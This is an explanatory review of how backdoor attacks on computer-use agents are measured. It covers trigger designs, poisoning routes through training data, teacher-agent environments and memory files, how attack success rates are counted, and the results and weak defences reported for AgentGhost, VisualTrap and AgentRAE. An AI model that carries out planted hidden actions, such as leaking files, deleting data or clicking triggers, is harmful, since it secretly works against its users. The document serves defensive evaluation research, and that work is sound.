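# Measuring how well computer-use agents withstand backdoor attacks, and how well defences work

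## Backdoors in computer-use agents and how a test is set up

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone for its user. It reads the screen, a web page or files, and it clicks, types or issues commands until it has finished the task. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in an agent that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the agent works normally, so ordinary use gives little warning. Researchers therefore plant backdoors in agents in the laboratory and measure how reliably the trigger activates them and how well defences stop them. An early general study, *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024), sorted these attacks by what the attacker achieves and where the trigger appears. Later work has extended the tests to agents that look at a screen and click.

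### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model first requests a screenshot, and a program on the user's side takes one and sends it back. The model then responds with an action, such as a left click at the coordinates of the browser icon. The program performs the click and returns a new screenshot. The model next clicks the search field, types "pictures of cats", and continues through the results page and the save dialog. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting another action, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes the same cycle for that company's models.

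The model receives information about the computer only through observations, and it acts on the computer only through a program that executes its actions. A tester adds a trigger to the observations. A defence can act on either the observations or the actions.

A step is one observation and one action, and an episode is the whole sequence of steps for one task. Saving the cat picture might take six or seven steps. In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a phone agent that receives the user's goal, the current screen, the history of earlier actions and some supplementary data at each step. The agent then predicts an action type, such as a click, and its parameters, such as where to click.

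The distinction greatly affects the figures. An agent that gets 86% of individual steps right would complete ten in a row without a mistake only about 22% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent and it never recovers from one. For an attacker, however, a single triggered step can be enough to leak a file, no matter how well the agent handles the other nine.

Current products also make it less clear what counts as one step. Claude can return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, and one call may then contain many actions, with loops and conditions. A per-step figure from a paper in which every step is one click does not carry over directly to these agents.

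### Backdoor, trigger and prompt injection

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor as malicious behaviour that "remains dormant under normal execution" and activates only when a specific trigger is present. The trigger might be an icon on the screen or a phrase in the task. The agent in the example saves the cat picture when there is no trigger, but when there is one, it might click on something else, or save the picture and also send a private file to a stranger. *SlowBA* (2026) describes a backdoor whose only effect is to make the agent respond very slowly, so the planted behaviour need not be a wrong action. A test therefore has to specify what the attacker intended before anyone can count successful attacks.

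Most of the work on screen-reading agents is about backdoors put into the model's weights (its parameters) by training or direct editing. Every copy of the model then contains the backdoor. A backdoor can also be in stored state, which is outside the model in the agent's memory, workspace, or skill files (saved instructions for particular kinds of task). Deleting the poisoned files removes this kind of backdoor, and a fresh installation of the same model does not have it.

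Researchers disagree about whether poisoned memory counts as a backdoor, so backdoor results in different papers can come from different kinds of tampering. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS or Ultron?*, a survey of threats to computer-use agents, reserve the term for behaviour inserted during training or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and class poisoned memory separately as a "memory attack". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, likewise leave memory and skill poisoning outside the scope of their detector. Feng and colleagues count poisoned memory as a backdoor, which let them test closed commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini without altering any weights.

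Prompt injection, by contrast, requires no earlier tampering with the agent. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a document. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Anthropic warns its customers that instructions on web pages or in images might override what the user asked for. If the results page in the cat example carried a banner with instructions to install a program, even an agent that nobody had tampered with might follow them.

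From the outside, this looks much like a backdoor firing, because something appears on the screen and the agent does something its user never requested. Kou and colleagues point out that a clean agent will also follow an injected overlay, so an alarm raised on an overlay is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. Testers can distinguish the two cases by showing the same screen to a clean copy of the same model. If the clean copy also misbehaves, the screen's content is enough to explain the behaviour. If only the suspect copy misbehaves under otherwise identical conditions, the difference must come from what someone did to that copy.

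### Where a backdoor can enter

The first way to plant a backdoor is through training data. Developers gather this data from the web, contractors and public datasets, and anyone who supplies part of it could insert examples that link a trigger to an unwanted action. NIST notes that such attacks may require only a relatively small portion of the data.

The base model is a second place an attacker can plant a backdoor. Most developers adapt a downloaded general model instead of training one from scratch, and whoever released that model could have put a backdoor in it. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

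An attacker can also use a less obvious route, the environment in which developers collect training examples. Many developers now run a strong "teacher" agent on websites and train a cheaper model on the record of what it did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that someone who controls part of that environment can corrupt the record without access to the dataset. A prompt injection against the teacher then leads to a backdoor in the weights of the model trained on its record.

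Anyone who can write to an agent's memory or skill files can plant a backdoor in them. This includes the supplier of a skill file and, in some designs, the author of any text the agent saves for later.

With these routes, a failure often becomes visible at a different stage from the one where its cause entered. This point is central to the account of agent failures in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which separates an agent's creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. A backdoor in the weights enters at creation and becomes visible in operation, possibly on the machine of someone who had no part in the training.

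Openly shared models add to the concern because users have to trust more people. Anyone can download an open model's weights, change them and publish the result. Users have good reason to use a ready-made model instead of training one. Cheng and colleagues report that training OS-Atlas, an open agent model, took 17 hours on 32 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In September 2025 they recorded about 3,300 downloads for one version of OS-Atlas and about 106,000 for one version of UI-TARS, another open agent. Kou and colleagues add that organisations often deploy these models faster than anyone can check their origin, and that a backdoored model would pass an acceptance test containing only clean cases.

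Download counts show how many users a tampered model could reach, but not whether anyone has tampered with one. Open weights also help defenders, since the detector that Kou and colleagues propose needs access to them. A user who downloads a model has that access, unlike the customer of a closed service. Cheng and colleagues include a malicious service provider among their possible attackers, and that provider's customers have much less to inspect.

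### The parts of a test

Researchers first make a victim model by planting a backdoor in a model themselves, so they know exactly what the trigger is and what should happen when it appears. Kou and colleagues made five victims from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images and text. Each victim had a different pairing of on-screen trigger and unwanted action. Two used the same trigger image but responded to it with different actions.

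The victim is then tested on two sets of cases, clean and triggered. In this study both came from AndroidControl, a public collection of recorded phone tasks. Kou and colleagues decided in advance that a victim was usable only if its clean performance dropped by at most 2 percentage points and its attack success rate, the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker intended, reached at least 80%. All five victims passed. They got between 85.6% and 86.8% of clean steps right, against 85.8% for a clean reference model, and their attack success rates ranged from 98.1% to 100%. Setting these thresholds beforehand guards against a defence looking effective only because the attack hardly worked.

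The defence, IDEA, is a detector that examines each step before the agent acts and hands suspicious ones to a person. Kou and colleagues ran it on 1,000 triggered steps per victim and counted a step as a real activation only if the victim carried out the attacker's action. Each victim had between 858 and 1,000 real activations. The low end, 85.8%, is well below the 98.1% minimum from the earlier check, so the two measures are not interchangeable even though they describe the same five models.

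They also ran three controls: a clean model that saw a trigger, triggered steps that the victim ignored, and a victim that saw a trigger belonging to another victim. No backdoor fires in these cases, so a detector that raised the alarm as often in them as when one does fire would be reacting to odd-looking screens. The basic comparison is simpler for a defence that alters the model itself, such as retraining. Researchers run the same clean and triggered cases before and after the change and measure how much each rate changes.

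The test depends on a scoring rule that stays the same throughout. Feng and colleagues use a separate check for each kind of task, such as unit tests for code and task completion for web shopping, and apply the same check to clean and triggered runs. In a small example of a strict rule from OpenAI's guide, the agent has to create a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and the script accepts the run only if the page shows "Badge ready: Mira", regardless of the model's own output. Such rules are easy to apply at scale, but Chen, Wu and colleagues note that they work poorly for behaviour whose harm depends on context. Some researchers instead use a second AI model as judge, which is more flexible but less consistent. The exact matching rule differs between papers, which affects the reported rates.

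### Recorded screens and live tasks

In a replay test, researchers show the agent recorded screens and compare its proposed action with the expected one. No one executes the action, so if the agent clicks the wrong icon at step three, step four still shows the recorded screen. Cheng and colleagues and Kou and colleagues both tested on recorded phone tasks. The method needs few resources, and it lets researchers compare the agent's actions on exactly the same screens with a defence on and off.

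In a live test, the agent works in running software and its actions have consequences. Boisvert and colleagues, for instance, used interactive web and customer-service tasks and repeated each experiment two or three times. Live tests can show whether the agent recovers from a mistake, whether the system blocks a harmful action, and whether an event at one step affects later ones.

The last of these matters most for backdoors in stored state. Feng and colleagues logged whole runs and, with a GPT-based model, found that the trigger persisted through later stages in 77.97% of attacks on memory, against 43.58% of attacks on planning. Scoring isolated steps would have missed this. Live testing is noisy because pages load late and windows change on their own. A difference between two runs may come from the defence or from chance, and it takes repeated runs to tell which.

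A replay figure measures how often the agent proposes the attacker's action on a given screen. Even a high figure does not show that the attack would have succeeded on a working machine.

### Why one number is not enough

Attack success rate alone can make crude attacks look more dangerous than they are. Cheng and colleagues applied two older methods, designed for text models, to OS-Atlas. With the first, the agent produced the attacker's action in 100% of triggered cases, but on clean tasks, the share of steps on which it chose the right type of action fell from 97.0% to 74.6%. With the second, that share fell to 72.5%. An agent that chooses the wrong type of action on about a quarter of ordinary steps would probably fail a developer's first round of checks.

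Clean performance alone is no better a guide, because a competent attacker leaves it intact. On clean steps, the five victim models in Kou and colleagues' study are indistinguishable from an untampered model. Defences should also be judged on both attack success and clean performance, because a defence that made the agent refuse every task would cut attack success to zero but make the agent useless.

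Feng and colleagues also report a third figure, the agent's success at the user's own task while the trigger is present. In one of their web tests, an attack on the planning stage of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the attacker's behaviour in 97.39% of triggered runs, and the agent passed the ordinary task check in 98.35% of the same runs. Cheng and colleagues describe how this can look to a user who asks for an alarm. The agent carries out one extra action along the way and sets the alarm correctly.

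## How attack success is counted

For backdoors, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the number of triggered inputs on which a model produces the attacker's chosen output, divided by the number of all triggered inputs. An agent produces actions as well as text, so the definition has to be slightly wider:

ASR = (triggered cases in which the event the attacker wanted occurred ÷ triggered cases counted) × 100%

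To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), researchers must decide what one case is, which event counts as success, and which cases belong in the denominator. These decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the agent stays the same, and readers often cannot tell which ones the researchers made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) reviewed work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. It found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

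### What one case is

If a tester runs one triggered task five times and the attack works once, the ASR is 20% when counted by run. It is 100% when counted by task, if a single successful run is enough to count the attack on that task as successful.

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a security test for agents that work alongside a simulated user, reports the per-run rate and an intermediate measure, the chance that an agent stays secure in all k runs of the same task. If the agent stayed secure in c of n runs, the estimate is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run was secure. In the example, c is 4 and n is 5, so the estimate for two runs is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and an attacker with two tries would succeed at least once 40% of the time.

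The right unit for counting attack success depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker gets many if the trigger is on a web page that the agent visits every day. If the trigger is in a single document that the agent reads once, the per-run success rate is the right measure.

Comparing attack success rates that use different units is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For each harmful request, the first method collected 392 responses and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the second submitted a single response. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^392). They also submitted undisguised harmful requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model with a reputation for caution. For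 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, so much of an attack's apparent strength may come from repeated tries.

For agents, evaluators must also choose whether to count attack success by step or by episode. If an attack works on 30% of triggered steps, and the steps are independent, it will succeed at least once in 76% of episodes with four triggered steps. *AgentRAE* (2026), a study of backdoors in phone agents, makes the same distinction for clean performance. One score is the share of steps that match the correct action, and the other is the share of tasks in which every step matches.

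### Which event counts as success

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 studies that attack AI agents and 11 security benchmarks, with considerable overlap between the two groups. They found that "attack success rate" could refer to any of six events:

- the model writes prohibited text
- the agent selects a malicious tool
- information leaks
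- the agent completes a harmful task
- one agent manipulates another
- something changes in an outside system

One benchmark checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in a simulated email or banking environment, while one study counts altered answers to multiple-choice questions. Both report their results as percentages under the same name.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SoK*, a review of security in multi-agent systems. Of the 44 evaluation works they audited, 13 calculated their own ASR, using different units and conditions for success. An ASR of 60% in one benchmark may therefore measure a different event from 60% in another, and readers cannot rank or average the two unless the definitions match. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to put the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR", and to state what event they counted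 and how they verified it. Neither review is specifically about computer-use agents. They also do not recalculate old results under a common definition, so it remains unclear how much the published rates would change.

Baek and colleagues propose that researchers separate at least three levels of success. Model compromise means that the attack changes the model's response. Agent compromise means that it changes the agent's goal, stored state, plan or selected action. System impact means that it causes a verifiable change in the system that is unauthorised, harmful or persistent. For example, a backdoor meant to make an agent send a private file to a stranger might only make the agent mention the file in its text, might only get as far as making it request the upload, or might result in the file reaching the stranger's server.

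The share of attempted attacks that fail varies, so completion rates can't be calculated from attempt rates alone. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a prompt-injection test for computer-use agents, reports both rates. On Amazon pages, Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted the injected task in 47.78% of cases and completed it in 31.67%, so about a third of the attempts failed. On BBC pages, it attempted the task in 19.44% of cases and completed it in 16.67%, so about one attempt in seven failed.

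Testing for the third level means inspecting the system afterwards. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of agents that read poisoned tool descriptions, counts an attack as successful only if a check finds evidence such as a newly created file or data that has left the machine. This standard is strict, but it misses harm that leaves no such evidence. Aleksandrov and colleagues give the example of a support agent that correctly refuses an unauthorised refund but discloses protected customer data in the same reply. They therefore check both the state of the system and what the agent wrote, and count the attack as successful if any check fails. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a prompt-injection benchmark for browser agents, fixes the criterion for each attack in advance and checks the agent's final answer, the changed state, or both.

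DUMA-Bench calculates attack success rate (ASR) as 100% minus the share of runs that pass every check, which gave 41.1% in runs with a simulated user. Some of the checks test for effects that should occur, so an agent that merely failed to complete a required step might raise the ASR even though the attacker gained nothing.

Depending on the attack, Kou and colleagues count it as successful if the click lands within 2% of the screen's width and height from the target point, if the click lands inside a marked box, or if the typed text matches exactly. They count a near miss as a failed attack. Their detector still flagged at least 94% of the near misses for three victim models, though two of those models had only two or three near misses each. For a fourth, it flagged 55%. In some of these near misses, the attack probably did trigger the backdoor, but the agent's action didn't meet the criterion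 for success.

For SlowBA, the backdoor that only slows the agent down, the event has to be a delay.

### Which cases enter the denominator

Some triggered cases cannot show whether an attack worked. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), a study of image models, excludes images that the model gets wrong without the trigger and images whose correct answer is the attacker's target. The second exclusion matters for agents as well. If the attacker wants the agent to press "back", and "back" is the right action on that screen, an agent with no backdoor will look hijacked for pressing it.

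Agents can also fail before the attack begins. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, planted malicious instructions in Android app content for 142 tasks. This is prompt injection, but the same counting problem arises with a backdoor whose trigger appears late in a task. They excluded every run in which the agent never reached the planted content, because those runs would otherwise count as resisting the attack. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried it out fully or in part. The first column of the table shows their published rates, and the other two are recalculated from the same counts.

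| Agent | Full or partial attacks, among runs that reached the content (published ASR) | Full attacks only, among the same runs | Full or partial attacks, among all 142 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.4% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

Leaving out partial attacks reverses the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GUI-Owl. Changing the denominator has the largest effect on MAI-UI-8B, a small model that failed to reach the planted content in 53 runs. The published denominator is suited to measuring how an agent behaves once it meets hostile content, while the full 142 is better for estimating how often this attack would succeed against people who use the agent today. However, an agent that is safe only because it fails to reach the hostile content will become less safe as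 it becomes more capable.

### Type match and exact match in AgentGhost

Cheng and colleagues built AgentGhost, a backdoor attack on phone agents, and tested it on recorded tasks from two public collections, AndroidControl and AITZ. Each case is a single step of a task. The attacker had three separate aims: to send the phone's device details to an outsider, to delete files, and to open a malicious web address.

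They score each step in two ways. The type match rate is the share of steps on which the agent chooses the expected type of action, such as a click or a scroll. The action match rate, or exact match, also requires the right parameter, such as the position of the click, the direction of the scroll or the text typed. For N steps:

Type match rate = (steps with the expected action type ÷ N) × 100%

Action match rate = (steps with the expected action type and the expected parameter ÷ N) × 100%

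Every exact match is also a type match, so the exact-match rate can never exceed the type-match rate. Both rates measure ordinary performance on clean steps, where the expected action is the one in the recording, and attack success on triggered steps, where the expected action is the attacker's.

Even under "exact" matching, a click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded position, a tolerance that *AgentRAE* also uses. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels, which could easily cover a neighbouring icon.

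The two rates can differ widely. SynAttack, an older attack that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison, achieved a type match of 91.0% on the device-details attack but an exact match of only 17.4%. The agent nearly always chose the attacker's type of action but rarely supplied the parameter the attacker wanted. The test used the OS-Atlas model on AndroidControl's "low-level" tasks, which give the agent an instruction for each step as well as the overall goal.

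Across three models and both versions of the AndroidControl tasks, SynAttack's exact match on this attack stayed between 12.6% and 17.4%. On AITZ it was between 85.1% and 93.6%, so the gap depends heavily on the tasks. Averaging over the three attacks hides the fact that this one hardly worked. On the low-level tasks, SynAttack's exact match was 94.4% for deleting files and 100% for opening the web address, which raised its overall figure to 70.1%.

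Since nobody executes the actions in a replay test, both rates stop at the second of the levels that Baek and colleagues propose.

### Why clean performance stands beside ASR

This comparison covers AgentGhost and three other attacks, AddSent, SynAttack and ICLAttack, on the low-level tasks. AddSent and SynAttack are the two older attacks that damaged OS-Atlas's ordinary performance.

| Model or attack | Attack, type match | Attack, exact match | Clean, type match | Clean, exact match |
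|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model | – | – | 97.0% | 75.8% |
| AddSent | 100.0% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 61.1% |
| SynAttack | 96.1% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 59.8% |
| ICLAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 76.4% |
| AgentGhost | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 76.4% |

AddSent and AgentGhost have nearly the same attack success, so only performance on clean tasks distinguishes them. AddSent and SynAttack each lowered the agent's type match on clean tasks by more than 20 points, and did so again on the high-level tasks, where the agent receives only the overall goal, and on AITZ. ICLAttack, by contrast, relies on examples in the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent keeps its ordinary performance, but it never produced the attacker's action.

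A more basic reason to report both figures is that only the clean figure distinguishes an agent with a real backdoor from one that carries out the attacker's action at every step, with or without the trigger. The second agent would have an ASR of 100%, but its behaviour would not be hidden and it would be useless for any task.

An agent loses the same amount of clean performance whether it misses an icon or leaks a file without any trigger, so a low clean figure does not show which kind of mistake it made. Telling the two apart requires a false activation rate, which *AgentRAE* measures with harmless notifications.

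Averages over clean tests can also hide damage. Cheng and colleagues say AgentGhost lowers ordinary performance by less than 1%. That holds for OS-Atlas on the low-level tasks and on AITZ, but on the high-level tasks its type match fell from 86.0% to 82.9%, and for scrolling alone from 85.6% to 70.8%. The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B lost 5.1 points of exact match on the same tasks. AddSent and SynAttack cause far larger losses, but a careful buyer with a good set of clean tests might still detect AgentGhost's.

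AgentGhost's exact match was at least 99.5% in almost every overall result, including those for two models with different designs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6. The exception was Qwen2-VL-7B on the low-level tasks, where the overall figure was 90.9% and the device-details attack reached only 73.3%.

### How the AgentGhost defences scored

Cheng and colleagues tried five defences on AITZ. Two alter the user's request before it reaches the agent. Onion deletes words that a small language model flags as out of place, and back-translation translates the request into German and back into English. The other three alter the model. Clean-tuning trains it further on clean examples. Fine-pruning disables some neurons, chosen by their activity on clean examples, and then does the same training. Self-reflection, Cheng and colleagues' own method, trains the model to prefer the correct action to a randomly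 chosen wrong one.

| Defence | Attack, type match | Attack, exact match | Clean, type match | Clean, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 72.3% |
| Onion | 87.8% | 87.6% | 92.9% | 71.7% |
| Back-translation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 92.3% | 70.3% |
| Clean-tuning | 80.8% | 80.6% | 93.4% | 70.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 94.2% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| Self-reflection | 87.5% | 22.1% | 91.9% | 71.4% |

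(The main results list 99.7% for the undefended attack on AITZ, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

No defence lowers clean performance by more than about two points, so the choice between them depends on attack success, and which defence is best depends on how success is counted. By type match, clean-tuning is best, and self-reflection is barely distinguishable from Onion. By exact match, self-reflection is best by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 22.1% against 80.6% for clean-tuning. The paper's abstract gives the 22.1% figure, but it would be just as accurate to report self-reflection's type-match rate of 87.5%.

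For the other four defences, the two rates are within two points of each other. When those defences fail, the agent carries out the attacker's action with the parameter the attacker wanted. Under self-reflection, the agent chose the attacker's type of action but gave it a different parameter on 65.4% of triggered steps. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundant actions and say that the defence needs further refinement.

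Type match is the better measure of whether a defence has removed the backdoor. A type match of 87.5% means that the trigger still controls what kind of action the agent takes, so it would be rash to call the model repaired. Exact match measures only whether this attacker would have got precisely what they wanted, and self-reflection did well by that measure.

Neither rate measures harm to the user. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, exact match counts the attack as a failure, even though the user has lost a folder. If it sends device details to an address that does not exist, type match counts a success, although nothing has leaked. To find out whether such actions do harm, a tester would have to let the agent act in a disposable environment and inspect the result. Self-reflection has not been tested this way, so the harm that remains could be well above or below what 22.1% suggests.

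Type match also works only when the attacker's type of action is rare in ordinary use. This is true of AgentGhost, whose unwanted actions are special commands that normal phone tasks do not contain. Type match would not work for an attack that redirects a click. Clicks make up 5,074 of the 8,444 steps in AndroidControl's test set, so an agent with no backdoor would score roughly 60%. For such attacks, the success rule has to include where the click lands.

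## Results for agents that act on screenshots

A backdoor in an agent that works from screenshots can change where the agent clicks, which action it takes or how long it takes to respond. In one recent case, the unwanted action varies with what is on the screen. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these effects. Each planted its backdoor in the weights of open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the scoring used recorded screens. Three report attack success rates (ASR) above 90% in their main tests. The fourth measures delay and reports no ASR. Commercial agents are now far more capable than these models, so the figures are better evidence of how backdoors behave than of the risk to people who use commercial agents today.

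### Where the agent clicks

To click on something, an agent has to turn a description such as "the search field" into a position on the screen, a skill called grounding. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in this skill. When the trigger is on the screen, the agent clicks on the trigger, even if its plan for the task is correct. An attack counts as successful if the position the model gives matches the trigger's.

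Ye and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2-VL in three settings:

- The model alone had to find elements on phone, desktop and web screens from a collection called ScreenSpot.
- The model became a complete agent through further training on clean task data, and they scored single steps of recorded phone tasks (from AITW) and web tasks (from Mind2Web).
- GPT-4o planned each task and the backdoored model only located the elements, on web and desktop tasks from OmniACT.

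In the first setting, ASR was 94.1% for the 2B model and 94.8% for the 7B model. Accuracy on clean screens stayed within a percentage point of the untampered models' 71.0% and 79.0%. The untampered models had an ASR of 2% to 3%, presumably because they sometimes gave the trigger's position by coincidence.

The backdoor survived the further training in the second setting. On web tasks, ASR was between 90.9% and 98.4% across both agent sizes. On phone tasks, it was between 72.5% and 75.0% for the 2B agent and between 86.0% and 91.4% for the 7B agent. Accuracy on clean steps rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most 2.5 points, which looks more like ordinary variation between training runs than damage from the backdoor.

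These agents were weak at ordinary tasks. On one part of Mind2Web, the 2B agent got 19.2% of clean steps right, but it went to the trigger in 94.0% of triggered cases. Responding to a planted signal is evidently much easier than doing the task, so poor task performance is no reason to expect a low ASR.

The only low attack success rates (ASRs) came from the third setting, where the two models scored 82.2% and 87.5% on web tasks but 39.0% and 41.6% on desktop tasks. The same models had scored about 97% and 98% on ScreenSpot's desktop screens, so the desktop setting alone cannot explain the drop. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is the much higher resolution of OmniACT's desktop images. Models of this kind shrink large images before processing them, which also alters the trigger. An ASR for desktop agents is therefore hard to interpret without the screen sizes.

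One defence was to retrain the backdoored model on clean grounding data. When the backdoor was only in the language part of the model, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set reduced ASR from about 80% to 40%. When the backdoor was in the image-processing part, even 50% had little effect. Model size also mattered. After the ordinary further training for phone tasks, a backdoor in the language part worked in 8.8% of triggered cases on one set of tasks for the 2B agent and in 60.9% for the 7B agent. Someone who tested only the 2B agent might have concluded that routine training mostly removes such a backdoor.

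### Which action the agent takes

*AgentRAE* measures a backdoor with several triggers, each tied to a different action. The main test used three actions: ending the task, returning to the home screen and clicking. A second test covered every type of action the agent supports, up to nine. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the action tied to the trigger on the screen.

The attacks targeted two phone agents built on the same 7B model, Qwen-VL-Chat. SeeClick-aitw worked on AITW tasks, and OdysseyAgent worked on GUIOdyssey, a collection of 8,334 recorded phone tasks that span 212 apps and average 15.3 steps. OdysseyAgent came in several versions, depending on whether the researchers split the data between training and testing at random, by app or by task.

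| Victim | ASR, three actions | ASR, all actions | False activation rate, all actions | Clean steps correct, before and after the three-action backdoor | Clean whole tasks correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick-aitw | 95.59% | 99.58% | 11.00% | 62.14% → 59.54% | 11.97% → 10.94% |
| OdysseyAgent, by app | 95.87% | 92.16% | 18.55% | 57.16% → 56.61% | 4.31% → 8.61% |
| OdysseyAgent, by task | 91.93% | 85.10% | 25.38% | 56.14% → 56.00% | 0% → 0% |
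| OdysseyAgent, random | 90.19% | 89.25% | 12.18% | 74.88% → 71.25% | 10.20% → 9.33% |

For SeeClick-aitw with three actions, the paper's text twice gives an ASR of 92.48%, but two of its tables give 95.59%. The table above uses 95.59% because that figure matches the average of the three per-action rates. SeeClick-aitw supports fewer action types than OdysseyAgent, so its "all actions" test covered seven types rather than nine.

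The attack worked less well in some conditions than on average. On the random split, the trigger for returning to the home screen worked in 76.52% of cases, compared with more than 96% for each of the other two triggers. ASR also fell when the screen size changed, to between 87.27% and 93.73% for the by-app version on three other phone resolutions. This drop was much smaller than the one on OmniACT's desktop images.

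The false activation rate is the share of clean screens with a harmless notification on which the agent took one of the attacker's actions. *AgentRAE* calls its rates of 11% to 25% low. They are low compared with its baseline, a simpler backdoor that had an ASR of 92.24% on SeeClick-aitw and a false activation rate of 88.00%. The agent with the simpler backdoor had mostly learned to react to any notification, but judged by ASR alone, it would have looked nearly as precise as the agent with *AgentRAE*'s own backdoor.

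In daily use, though, users would notice a false activation rate of 11% to 25%. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 notifications carry a trigger. The by-task version of OdysseyAgent would take the attacker's action about 9 times in response to those 10, and about 250 times in response to the other 990. The user would often see the agent misbehave when a message arrives, and would probably stop using it long before anyone worked out why. The small losses on clean steps do not reflect this problem, and the three-action results do not include a false activation rate.

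According to its abstract, the attack in *AgentRAE* circumvents eight defences, but the paper reports measurements for only three. It rules out the other five as impractical for agents, mostly because they require a complete list of the outputs an attacker might want. The three measured defences all alter the model, and they were tested using the random version of OdysseyAgent with the three-action backdoor.

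| Defence | ASR | Clean steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.19% | 71.25% |
| Fine-pruning | 88.87% | 70.00% |
| Neural attention distillation | 89.20% | 73.40% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 86.42% | 73.91% |

Fine-tuning was the most effective defence tested, but it still left an attack success rate of 86.42%. It also recovered most of the performance lost on ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only those tasks would see an improvement while the backdoor remained almost intact.

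### A high step rate in an agent that rarely finishes a task

The random version of OdysseyAgent took the attacker's action on 90.19% of triggered steps and completed 9.33% of clean tasks. Both can be true because the agent only has to respond correctly to one signal on a triggered step, but must match the recording at every step, about 15 on average, to complete a clean task.

The whole-task scoring is somewhat harsh because an agent fails if it reaches the goal by a different route from the one in the recording. Some of the failures may be tasks that the agent would have finished on a real phone.

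An agent's low competence does not protect the user if the attacker needs only one action, such as a click on a harmful link or an early end to the task. If the attacker needs the agent to log in to a bank first, an agent that rarely gets that far will rarely do the damage. The per-step success rate also does not apply to a plan that needs several triggered actions in a row. At 90.19% per step, three in a row would all work about 73% of the time, again assuming independence. *AgentRAE* did not measure that rate, because it scored each step separately on recorded screens.

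Low competence also makes comparing clean performance before and after the backdoor less informative. One version completed no tasks before or after the backdoor was added, so its score could not have fallen. Another version's score rose from 4.31% to 8.61%, but the backdoor is unlikely to have doubled the agent's ability. Whole-task success is probably too rare in this test to reveal moderate damage. The per-step scores are more useful here, and they fell by between 0.14 and 3.63 points.

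A user of one of these agents would struggle to notice an attack from its results, because about nine tasks in ten fail anyway. A sudden wrong action would stand out more in a highly reliable agent, but that agent would also reach more points where a wrong action could do serious harm.

### The pop-up attack at 86% and at 2%

*AgentRAE* also compares its backdoor with attacks that need no tampering with the model. One is the pop-up attack from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). Agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average in the original study, but an adapted version of the attack succeeded in only 1.36% to 2.48% of cases in *AgentRAE*. Another such attack, which uses misleading notifications, did no better there.

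Zhang and colleagues tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks in running software. The attack success rate (ASR), which they measured as the share of steps with a pop-up on which the agent clicked it, ranged from 62.1% to 100% across models and settings. *AgentRAE* used a setup that differed in almost every respect.

| | Original study | Baseline in *AgentRAE* |
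|---|---|---|
| Agents | Large general-purpose models | 7B models trained for phone tasks |
| Where the text appeared | A clickable pop-up on a desktop or web page | A phone notification |
| What the attacker knew | The user's request, by default | Nothing about the request |
| What counted as success | A click on the pop-up | One of three actions the attacker chose |
| Test | Running software | Recorded screens |

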